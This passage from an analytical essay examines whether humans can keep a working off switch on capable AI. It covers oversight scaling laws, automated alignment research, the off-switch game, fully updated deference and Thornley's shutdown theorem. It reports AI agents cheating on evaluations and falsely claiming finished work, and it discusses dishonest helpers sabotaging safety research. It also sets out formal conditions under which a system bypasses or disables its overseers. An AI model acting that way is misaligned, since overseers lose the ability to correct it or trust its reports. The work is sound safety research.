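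The definition also permits some manipulation. A system might cure cancer while talking people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person who weighed the cure against the manipulation would leave it on.

### How well people judge capable systems now

People deciding whether to stop a system need some idea of what it can do. METR measures this with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Anyone relying on this measure would know that the model was near or above the 16-hour limit, but not how far above it might be.

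This is a limit of one set of tests, not of human judgement in general, because longer tasks would extend the scale. But people have to write those tasks and check the answers, which takes more time as the tasks get longer, and developers may release new models before a new set is ready.

An operator who sees something odd may also ask the system to explain itself. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Nobody in these tests was deciding whether to shut a system down, and an engineer with access to the logs may be harder to persuade than a potential donor. Still, a convincing explanation from a system this persuasive is weak evidence that its action was harmless.

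*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that people can make serious mistakes in judgment even when no system is trying to fool them. It concerns alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Many tasks in this field have no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors when judging them. One such task is deciding what a test on a weak, safe model shows about a strong one.

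Training on human approval makes this worse, because it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. For example, reviewers might catch nine in ten coding errors but only one in ten unjustified conclusions. A system that learns from their feedback will soon write clean code, but its conclusions will improve very little, so its reports will look more reliable than they are.

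Current models already produce some misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The testers could catch this easily because they knew nobody could do the tasks. Reviewers of work on an open research question have no such knowledge to check it against.

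It is also hard to judge how much evidence several tests provide together. If ten safety tests each miss a certain fault 20% of the time, and they fail independently, all ten will miss it in about one case in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, such as that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, and that assumption is wrong 5% of the time, they will all miss the fault in at least one case in 20. A laboratory that treated the tests as independent would then be far too confident in the combined result, even if each test worked as well as its designers claimed.

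Self-improving systems can also change how people measure them. Pu and colleagues report that the scores a system uses to accept its own updates can rise while its answers get worse on independent checks. If the system can also revise the scoring rules, its score may rise only because the rules changed.

Physicists also mistakenly believed for decades that an aether carried light waves, until experiments and better theory forced them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot rely on this kind of correction. Researchers might discover their mistake by observing a dangerous system already in use, when it may be too late to switch it off.

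### Reluctance to stop a useful system

Someone who correctly sees a danger may still have good reason not to use the switch. Carey and Everitt mention a system that runs an electricity network, where an abrupt shutdown could be dangerous. They also describe a loophole in which a system makes itself so indispensable that stopping it would do great harm, so even a vigilant person need not ask it to stop. They therefore require caution as well as obedience.

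Suppose that leaving a faulty hospital system on would cause an expected 50 units of harm, while turning it off would cause 80 because the staff have no other way to schedule operations. The hospital should leave it on. If the staff keep a paper schedule that reduces the harm from stopping to 10, the hospital should turn the system off. The fault is the same in both cases, so whether the switch is useful depends on how well the hospital has prepared to work without the system.

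Such dependence is likely to grow with the capability gap. As AI systems become more capable, keeping decisions with humans becomes less competitive and less feasible, according to Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. If a laboratory has to stop the AI systems that do its research, for example, its staff may not have written the training code themselves for a year and may need the stopped systems to explain it.

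Managers can also see the harm from stopping more easily than the harm from continuing. They know immediately how much money a lost training run costs, but they may never find out whether the run would have caused an accident. A laboratory can offset this somewhat by rehearsing shutdowns and agreeing in advance on what evidence would require one, so that it isn't deciding this for the first time when a great deal of money is at stake.

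### Using weaker AI systems to oversee stronger ones

The main proposal for keeping human judgement adequate is to have AI systems help with it. People first check a system they can understand. That system helps them oversee a somewhat stronger one, which then helps with a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this approach, called nested oversight, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

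They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees, and gave each model a rating in both roles. The ratings work as in chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the other system's is *X*, the overseer wins with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((X − G)/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time, but if it is 400 points behind, it wins about 9% of the time.

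These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. A gap of 400 points on that scale means people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times as often as the weaker model's. How much such a gap matters for oversight depends on how much general capability improves a model's play in the game.

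They described the relationship between a model's general capability and its rating as a curve in three parts. Below some level of capability, a model cannot play the game at all, so its rating is flat. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line. It becomes flat again once the model plays so well that further capability makes no difference, as with two perfect players at noughts and crosses. The slope of the middle part can differ between the overseer and the system it oversees. As models improve, oversight becomes easier if the overseer's line is steeper and harder if the other system's line is steeper.

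Engels and colleagues had models play four games, fitted these curves, and calculated how often nested oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general capability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
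| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, though it is much higher than the other three figures. All four figures are far too low for a safety measure, and they fall further as the gap grows.

An invented example shows why dividing the gap into steps can help, but only up to a point. Suppose both lines have the same slope, the gap in general capability is 800 points, and the game favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides are equally capable. In a single step, the overseer is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With two steps, the overseer has an even chance in each contest but must win both, which happens 25% of the time. With four steps, it wins each contest 76% of the time and all four 33% of the time. With eight steps, each contest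 is easier still, but the overseer must win so many that its chance of winning them all falls to 27%.

If the game doesn't favour the overseer, adding steps lowers the chance of success. Across the same 800 points, one step would succeed 1% of the time and two steps 0.8%. A longer chain is useful only in games where the overseer has an advantage over an equally capable opponent. For example, an inspector has such an advantage if she can read a system's code but the system cannot read hers.

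In three of the four games, general capability helped overseers more than the systems they oversaw. The exception was Backdoor Code, where stronger models were more likely to write a working backdoor but no better at hiding one. Laboratories have some choice about how they check their systems, and these results suggest choosing tasks in which added capability helps the overseer more than the system.

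Engels and colleagues ran single-step games and used the fitted curves to calculate results for a full chain, which they did not run. The calculation assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. The models, including GPT-4o, were deceptive because the experimenters told them to be, and several of the games were simple. Real systems might be better or worse at both roles. The estimates are most useful for comparing types of oversight and are a poor guide to the chance that a real laboratory would lose control.

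Even a much more reliable chain could eventually fail, because a laboratory has to repeat it for each new generation. Engels and colleagues describe this risk with a half-life, the time it takes for the chance that people still have control to fall to one half. If each generation carries a 1% chance of permanent failure, the half-life is about 69 generations. That is nearly six years at one generation a month, or about ten weeks at one a day.

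### Whether oversight can keep pace

A laboratory could try to keep oversight from falling behind by devoting more of its effort to oversight. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doing this prevents runaway growth, but oversight still falls behind.

Capability *A* starts at 1. If AI systems do all the research and work only on capability, it follows the runaway equation from the previous section, dA/dt = A². The laboratory therefore moves more and more of its AI research effort to oversight as capability rises, and leaves a share of only 1/√A for capability. Capability then grows more slowly:

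dA/dt = (A/√A)² = A

This gives A = eᵗ, which is ordinary exponential growth. The explosion never happens.

The rest of the effort goes to oversight, *S*, which improves according to:

dS/dt = (1 − 1/√A) × A / S

Because the equation divides by *S*, oversight becomes harder to improve as it gets better. The solution is S² = S₀² + 2(eᵗ − 1) − 4(e^(t/2) − 1), where S₀ is the starting level of oversight. After a long time, *S* is close to √2 × e^(t/2), so the ratio of oversight to capability shrinks towards zero. In the table, oversight and capability both start at 1.

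| Time | Capability | Share of effort on oversight | Oversight | Oversight divided by capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 63% | 2.6 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 148 | 92% | 15.8 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.3% | 208 | 0.009 |

By time 10, the laboratory devotes almost all its effort to oversight and has still fallen behind by a factor of more than 100. This is because the example assumes that doubling the effort makes capability improve four times as fast, while oversight grows roughly as the square root of all the work ever put into it. Doubling oversight therefore takes four times the work.

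Nobody has measured these returns, and other values give the opposite result. If oversight research had the same returns as capability research in this example, oversight would eventually grow as e^(2t) and far exceed capability. Li and colleagues also show that, if the share of effort stays fixed, its size doesn't affect which of the two ends up ahead in the long run, except in one borderline case. They conclude that researchers should measure how much progress a given amount of oversight research brings, as well as how much money goes into it.

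They also warn that using the ratio to judge whether oversight is adequate is a modelling assumption. It makes sense if the overseer has to follow the reasoning of the system it oversees, but less sense if the overseer only has to check something fixed, such as whether the code still contains the routine that receives the stop command. A 208-fold improvement in the overseer might be plenty for that, however capable the other system has become. A policy that doesn't change the long-run trend can still give people more time before capability reaches a dangerous level.

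### What automated safety research has achieved

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether safety work can speed up along with AI. The researchers asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistaken beliefs, and power seeking.

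Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. An agent would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, and train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one more test for each problem entirely secret from them.

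The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the secret test for all ten problems. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

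Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair contest. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The result does show that agents can try many methods cheaply, since the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

One of their tests resembles a step of nested oversight. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The result is encouraging, but the models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index (156 and 158). The early version had also already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was trying to raise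 that version's score on the same audit used to measure the outcome.

A monitor also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and in others it disguised training data that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported method. However, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that confirmed the cheating, so it might have missed tricks that the agents didn't recognise as cheating either.

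The study's main limit is that every problem already had good tests. If nobody has noticed a new kind of failure, agents have no score to improve. None of the ten problems was resistance to shutdown, and the researchers did not check whether the improvements lasted through extensive further training on other tasks.

Harder problems would also slow the agents down. An agent that runs 30-minute trials one after another can finish 48 in a day. If a failure appears only after a system has worked for three days, the same 48 trials take nearly five months. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

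### Handing safety work to AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people should try very hard to automate this research despite the risks. He describes one feedback loop in which better AI systems speed up progress in capability, and another in which they help people handle still better systems safely. If the first loop accelerates while safety work has to wait for a small number of slow humans, he expects those humans to run out of time unless developers hold capability back considerably.

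Carlsmith separates research by how people can check it. Some work aims to raise a number, and anyone can see whether it went up. Ordinary science is harder to check, but people have a good record of checking it through experiments and mathematics. Conceptual work is the hardest to check because, as in philosophy, people can only think about whether an argument is right. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental safety research, and would use it to develop better ways of checking conceptual safety research.

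The agents in Chen and colleagues' study did the easiest of these kinds of work, so their success supports the beginning of Carlsmith's plan more than the rest of it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that experiments can help people get from there to the harder part. People still have to make a conceptual judgement about whether results from today's model apply to tomorrow's. If the experimental methods do predict how later models behave, Carlsmith's plan becomes much more plausible. But a prediction doesn't help people decide when to stop if they find out whether it was right only after giving the later model real power.

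A more serious objection is that the AI helping people judge safety may be working against them. If each generation provides the evidence that the next is safe, a dishonest system could sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. It could then approve an equally dishonest successor, which would assess the one after that. Its helpfulness in earlier tests would make this worse, because people would have come to rely on it.

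Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, discusses this kind of handover in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*. One reply there to the worry about dishonest helpers is that people might be able to detect the particular thought the deception requires. A helper would have to plan to do months of work properly and then defect once it had the job of building its successor. According to this reply, which is tentative, detecting that plan is easier than making a system's good behaviour carry over to very different conditions.

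That is a reasonable hope for systems whose reasoning people can read. It helps less with the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because a system that makes an honest mistake has no deceptive reasoning to detect. A laboratory would need other ways to find such mistakes, such as repeating important work with another developer's system and comparing the results.

How much of the research people hand over also matters. Carlsmith distinguishes automated research under human supervision from a complete hand-off, in which people no longer contribute anything meaningful to its safety or quality. Supervisors might let AI systems work without waiting for approval, review the results as they appear, and step in only when they see a problem. This avoids much of the delay that approval would cause, but supervisors still need to recognise the problem.

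Redwood Research considers letting AI systems do nearly all the work of developing successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. It suggests that this would be safest with systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, which would keep the capability gap small at handover. But strategic decisions include when to stop, so people would then depend on the AI systems' vigilance as well as their own.

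A laboratory can get some of the benefit with less trust if it lets any helper pause a run but never restarts one on a helper's approval alone. A dishonest helper could then waste time with false alarms or fail to report a danger, but it could not override an alarm from anyone else. The rule would not make the remaining human judgements easier, and a laboratory in a hurry would be tempted to drop it.

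## Why a more capable system may have less reason to accept shutdown

Even if people notice a problem in time and rightly decide to stop the system, the switch fails if the system blocks the shutdown. The usual argument that a system might do this assumes only that it has a task it cannot finish once it is off.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", or tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them, including one toward self-protection. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, made the more general claim that capable agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, which is known as instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if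 it has been switched off.

A more skilful system can have a stronger reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch the coffee robot off before it gets back. A clumsy robot that disabled the switch first would run out of time and fail on 10% of its trips, so it does better to leave the switch alone. A more skilful robot would fail on only 1% of trips after disabling the switch, so it does better to disable it. Neither robot places any value on its own survival, since its only goal is to fetch coffee.

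Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests the general claim with decision theory and finds that rational agents with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. This gives some support to Omohundro and Bostrom, but a bias across all possible agents is weak evidence about the one a laboratory has built, because designers choose goals on purpose. They might choose one that gives the system a reason to leave its switch alone.

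### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) proposed such a goal. In the paper, a robot tries to do whatever is best for a particular person but is unsure what that is. It is considering one action, which is worth *U* to her and is harmful if *U* is negative. She knows *U* but cannot write her preferences down for the robot.

The robot has three options. It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by telling her what it plans to do and waiting for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

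If she is rational, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Deferring is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)] on average, where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Without her, the robot must make a single choice for all those possibilities, so the best it can do is the larger of E[*U*] and 0. The gain from deferring is the difference:

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

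The robot has nothing to lose by asking the person who can switch it off, even when it is fairly confident in its plan, because she stops it only when the action would be harmful. It expects to gain by asking whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. If she switches it off, it has avoided an action it would not have wanted to take.

The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast her with lightning, which might also switch the robot off, but does so whether or not the action is good. If the robot knows an action is worth 1 and there is a 10% chance of a random shutdown while it waits, waiting is worth only 0.9. A robot that treats the person as a random hazard therefore has reason to avoid her.

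How much the robot gains by deferring depends on how uncertain it is about *U*. Suppose its beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation that measures how spread out they are. The table gives the gain from deferring to a person who is always right and to one who makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, regardless of *U*. The last column gives the highest error rate at which deferring is still worthwhile.

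| Standard deviation | Chance the action is harmful | Gain if she is always right | Gain if she is wrong 5% of the time | Highest error rate for deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | +0.40 | +0.31 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | +0.08 | +0.02 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | +0.004 | −0.05 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | almost 0 | −0.05 | 0.0002% |

If the person never makes mistakes, the robot's reason to defer to her weakens as it becomes more certain, but never becomes a reason not to defer. But if she errs 5% of the time, the gain from deferring reaches zero when the robot's uncertainty falls to a standard deviation of about 0.88. Below that, the robot expects to do better by bypassing her.

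Of 1,000 actions at a standard deviation of 0.5, about 977 are good and 23 are harmful. She stops about 22 of the harmful ones, but she also stops 49 of the good ones by mistake. Most of the harmful actions do only slight harm, about 0.2 units each, while each good action provides about 1 unit of benefit. Her decisions therefore prevent about 4 units of harm and give up 50 units of benefit.

A robot can cross this threshold just by learning. Suppose its estimate of *U* starts with a standard deviation of 2, and each time it sees how people react to a similar action, it gets another estimate that is off by about 2. After *n* observations, its standard deviation is 2/√(*n* + 1). If its best guess stays at 1, five observations bring the standard deviation down to 0.82, and it no longer has a reason to defer, even though its goal is still to do what is best for her.

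More careful people would only delay this. If the person were wrong 1% of the time instead of 5%, the threshold would fall from 0.88 to about 0.58, and reaching it in this example would take 11 observations instead of five.

People benefit when a robot stops deferring to them, as long as its beliefs are accurate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows quite well what it should do and the child doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the robot's beliefs are wrong. Suppose an action is really worth −3, while the robot believes it is worth 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The robot considers a value as low as −3 practically impossible, so it expects a worse result if it asks first, and it goes ahead.

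### Different kinds of human error

A flat 5% error rate is crude, because people make more mistakes when a decision is close. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a person who usually gets important decisions right but is little better than a coin toss when the action is worth almost nothing either way. If the robot's beliefs are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain is:

gain = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

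π(*U*) is the chance that she allows an action worth *U*, and π′ is how steeply that chance rises as the action gets better. P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first part is what the robot learns from her decision, and it shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes certain. The second part is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random, and it remains even when the robot is certain. If she wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 5% of the time, a robot that is certain of that value expects to lose 0.05 by asking, the same as with the flat error rate.

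In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped the bell-curve assumption and allowed any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. The robot's decision in their model depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average benefit if it is good, the average harm if it is bad, and how reliable the person is in each case. When the robot would otherwise act, deferring is worthwhile if the harm the person prevents is greater than the benefit lost when she stops good actions.

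Stopping good actions therefore weakens the robot's reason to defer much more than missing harmful ones does. At every level of uncertainty in the table, the robot still has a reason to defer to someone who misses half of all harmful actions but never stops a good one, yet once the standard deviation is 0.5, it has no reason to defer to someone who catches every harmful action but stops 5% of the good ones. As the capability gap widens, a cautious laboratory may have to stop many more sound training runs, but a system that learns how often its overseers do this has less reason to defer to them.

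*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related trade-off that Milli and colleagues found between obedience and results. If people are not perfectly rational, a system with a good model of them can serve them better by working out what they really want than by following their instructions literally. But if its model is bad, the same reasoning leads it to ignore an instruction that it should have followed.

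Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, thought it odd that Wängberg and colleagues represent a fallible person as someone who sometimes tries to minimise her own utility. Benavoli and colleagues instead model her as having trouble telling apart options of similar value. Before the robot chooses, she also sends it her preferences between pairs of options.

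Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to learn how much butter a woman likes in her risotto. She tells it, for example, that she prefers 6.5 units to 3.5. Eight such comparisons give it a rough estimate of her taste, and after 30, its estimate produces the same preferences as her own. The researchers again found that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. They also found that she has no incentive to lie to it. The original result therefore holds under a more realistic account of how the robot learns, but its weakness remains, because the comparisons that make the robot useful also reduce the uncertainty that made it defer.

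### When the system sees more than the person

So far we have assumed that the person knows exactly what the action is worth. That is doubtful when the system is better than people at its work. Without this assumption, the system may have no reason to defer, even if the person never makes a reasoning error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) analyzes this case, with the person and the system each seeing only part of the situation.

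Suppose an AI system at a waterworks can open a relief valve. It can see whether the pressure is high, but only the operator can see whether a repair crew is working downstream. High and low pressure are equally likely, and so are the presence and absence of a crew. Opening the valve has these values:

| | No crew | Crew present |
|---|---|---|
| High pressure | +5 | +1 |
| Low pressure | +3 | −6 |

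If the system always defers, the operator lets it open the valve when no crew is present and stops it when one is, because opening the valve with a crew present is worth −2.5 units on average. This yields 2 units on average. If the system instead opens the valve without asking when the pressure is high and defers only when it is low, the average rises to 2.25 units, the most anyone could achieve even with all the information. So even though the operator reasons perfectly and wants the same thing as the system, both do best when the system sometimes bypasses her.

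A pressure gauge for the operator would let the system defer every time without losing anything. A camera that showed the system the crew would have the opposite effect, because the system would never need to ask. However, Garber and colleagues found that giving either side more information can make the system defer more or less, depending on the case. A laboratory therefore can't assume that better monitoring tools will make its systems more willing to wait for a decision.

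### When the system has learned the wrong goal

All of these games assume that the designers have correctly programmed how the system learns what people want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the designers make a programming mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general approach behind the off-switch game, a system works out a person's goals from her behaviour.

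In Carey's example, the system chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value the risky plan has. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the code makes the system count the −50 outcome as +54, and the system doesn't account for the possibility of this error.

When the person orders the faulty system to abandon a disastrous plan, the system can change which outcome it expects. But it values the plan at 2 under one outcome and 54 under the other, and shutting down at 0, so it carries on whatever it concludes from her order. This happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average result across all cases by 2.5 units. The other 95% can raise that average by at most 1.9, so people lose overall whatever instructions they give.

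Carey then added code that forces the system to stop when told. The person can now order the safe plan and shut the system down if it starts on the risky one anyway. She gets 1 unit in the 90% of cases where the code is correct and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.9. This works only if the system cannot avoid the states in which the stop command applies. If the faulty system can avoid them, it does, and people again lose on average.

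Carey therefore calls the theorems about uncertain systems "no substitute for a working shutdown button". They guarantee deference if the designers have made no relevant mistake, but mistakes are the main reason for having a button. More intelligence doesn't fix the sign error, because the system interprets all its evidence through the faulty code, but it does make the system better at finding a way around the button.

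The philosopher Sven Neth raised two doubts about the off-switch game in 2025. A system might not value learning what people prefer, and so have no reason to ask. Or it might value learning but have reason to doubt that it would learn their actual preferences.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limitation. In their game, the robot can learn more about *U* only by letting the person decide. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then choose for itself.

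In the table's first row, where the standard deviation is 2, deferring to a person who is wrong 5% of the time gains 0.31. If the robot could instead disable the switch, study people until it knew *U* exactly, and act only if *U* was positive, it would gain 0.40 minus whatever it lost by studying them. It would therefore prefer to disable the switch if that loss was less than 0.09. A system that is better at research would presumably lose less. In this example, the robot has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is very uncertain about *U*, because it expects to become less uncertain.

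Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a deliberately silly example. An AI system thinks people want the universe filled with blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and considers each equally likely. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, so the system concludes that blue paperclips were wrong.

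If the system picks one of the other two theories, it has a 50% chance of being right, and if it makes half of what each theory calls for, it achieves half of what it could. It could also let itself be switched off. People would then pursue what they really want, which might be better than 50% by the system's own standards. With a million theories left instead of two, even a slight overlap between the system's goal and what people would do makes shutdown the best of these options.

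But the system could also refuse to be switched off, find out which of its theories is correct and act on it fully, and it prefers this to every other option. If all its theories were wrong, people would have been relying on its uncertainty to make it stop, but that uncertainty would only have given it a reason to study them more closely.

Russell objected that the example guarantees failure by assuming a system that gives no weight to the possibility that people want something other than office supplies. He described a system that starts with very weak assumptions and gradually narrows them, acting cautiously and asking permission as it goes. He wrote that absolute certainty in a false belief "should never happen". On this view, the system's uncertainty about human preferences need never vanish, so it would always have some reason to defer. Russell also thought a nearly correct system might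 be good enough. If its goal were so close to ours that pursuing it gave us 99.9% of what we could have had, we would probably do far better than by our own efforts.

Yudkowsky answered that a system will stop asking once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth the trouble of getting it, even if it is still uncertain. He added that it can foresee that moment and protect itself until then. He also doubted that anyone knows how to specify a learning rule that would end up close to human values. He argued that an imperfect rule would produce a system that doesn't let anyone correct the rule, and that nobody would need to switch off a system built with a perfect one.

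According to Astral Codex Ten, the main disagreement is over whether the system could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct. Carey's sign error is a small example of such a model. Russell's broad starting assumptions would help against many of these mistakes, since a system that allowed for errors in its own code could treat a shutdown order as evidence of one. But Carey points out that reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values takes far too much computation. Designers would have to use approximations, and any of these could leave out the possibility that matters.

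Even if Russell is right that some uncertainty always remains, a system that expects people to make mistakes needs more than a little uncertainty to have a reason to defer to them. At a standard deviation of 0.5, it assigns a 2.3% chance to harm, which is too low to make deferring to someone with a 5% error rate worthwhile. Some uncertainty may also be irrelevant to the decision. Benavoli and colleagues note that a person's choices reveal the order of her preferences but never the exact utility behind them. A robot can therefore learn which risotto she prefers, and make it without asking, while remaining unsure of its exact utility to her.

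On the other hand, the system's reason to defer in the game depends on its uncertainty about one particular action. A system that knows exactly what people like to eat could still be very unsure whether they would want it to redesign the electricity grid. If more capable systems keep proposing things that nobody has tried, their uncertainty about those plans could stay high. But people are more likely to misjudge such plans, and the reason to defer disappears at an error rate of 22% even when the standard deviation is 2.

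Designers could keep a system deferring for longer by making it more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the system less useful to people, because its value is highest when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss from exaggerating the uncertainty grows with the number of actions the system has to choose from, so it would be greatest for a system with many options, such as one that runs a research programme.

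### Thornley's theorem

The off-switch game is about one kind of goal, namely to serve a person whose preferences are uncertain. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out before criticising it. An agent has a shutdown button that somebody may press. It can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

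- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes one option at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting something it likes better.
- It doesn't care if probability moves from one outcome to another that it likes equally well.
- It plans by working backwards, predicting what it would choose later and using this to decide what to do now.
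- It doesn't mind tampering with the button as such, and cares only about what follows from it.

Under these conditions, the agent will reliably act to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

Suppose an agent values the future at 10 if nobody presses the button and 4 if somebody does, and that there is a 50% chance of a press. Leaving the button alone is worth 7. If tampering can cut the chance of a press to 10%, tampering is worth 9.4, so the agent tampers. It would do the same with a much weaker preference, such as values of 10 and 9.9, because tampering would be worth 9.99 and leaving the button alone 9.95.

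Almost any preference about being on or off is therefore enough to cause one problem or the other. A more capable agent can usually achieve more by staying on, so it would more often prefer the future in which the button isn't pressed, and it would have more ways to influence whether the button is pressed. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, designers have to build an agent that either has no preference between the two futures or violates one of the six assumptions.

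### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad thinks this would need substantial further assumptions to support the fear that people could not shut down a system about to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.

His objection to instrumental convergence is that agents may have many goals at once. Staying on may help with one of them and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Many goals would also suffer badly in a catastrophe. A system that runs a hospital, for example, could not treat its patients if the catastrophe killed them. To conclude that it would resist shutdown on the way to a disaster, one has to assume that it gives human welfare no weight, or too little to outweigh its other goals. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments don't show that a system would value human welfare so little.

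This objection is strong against the claim that nearly any goal leads to catastrophic resistance, but weaker for ordinary faults, which are also a reason to have an off switch. If a research system has deleted a safety check to save time, for example, continuing to run may not conflict with any of its goals. Thorstad limits his argument to catastrophes and leaves open whether systems would resist shutdown after ordinary faults. He also sets aside whether they would repair a broken switch or preserve it as they change.

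Thorstad argues against Thornley that an agent's preferences can change when somebody asks it to stop. His dog wants to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Likewise, a system might prefer to stay on until somebody asks it to shut down, and then prefer to shut down because the request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. The off-switch game uses the same idea. Such a system can satisfy all six assumptions and still accept shutdown, because after the request it expects a better future with the button pressed.

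This reply has the same weakness as the off-switch game. The system learns something from a request only if it thinks the people making the request might know something it doesn't. If it has predicted the request and believes the request comes from a misunderstanding, it learns almost nothing from it.

Thorstad's other reply, which doesn't depend on evidence, is to deny the last of the six assumptions. A system that cares about respecting people's wishes would see a difference between ignoring a request and complying with it, even if the consequences were the same, so it would object to tampering in itself. This blocks the theorem, but only if somebody has given the system that kind of respect. Thornley argued that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its button. Thorstad answers that designers would need to train this aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing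 to cause a catastrophe and ignore people's pleas to stop. He says nobody has shown this, and compares the agent to his dog, which doesn't always obey him but which he is confident won't eat him.

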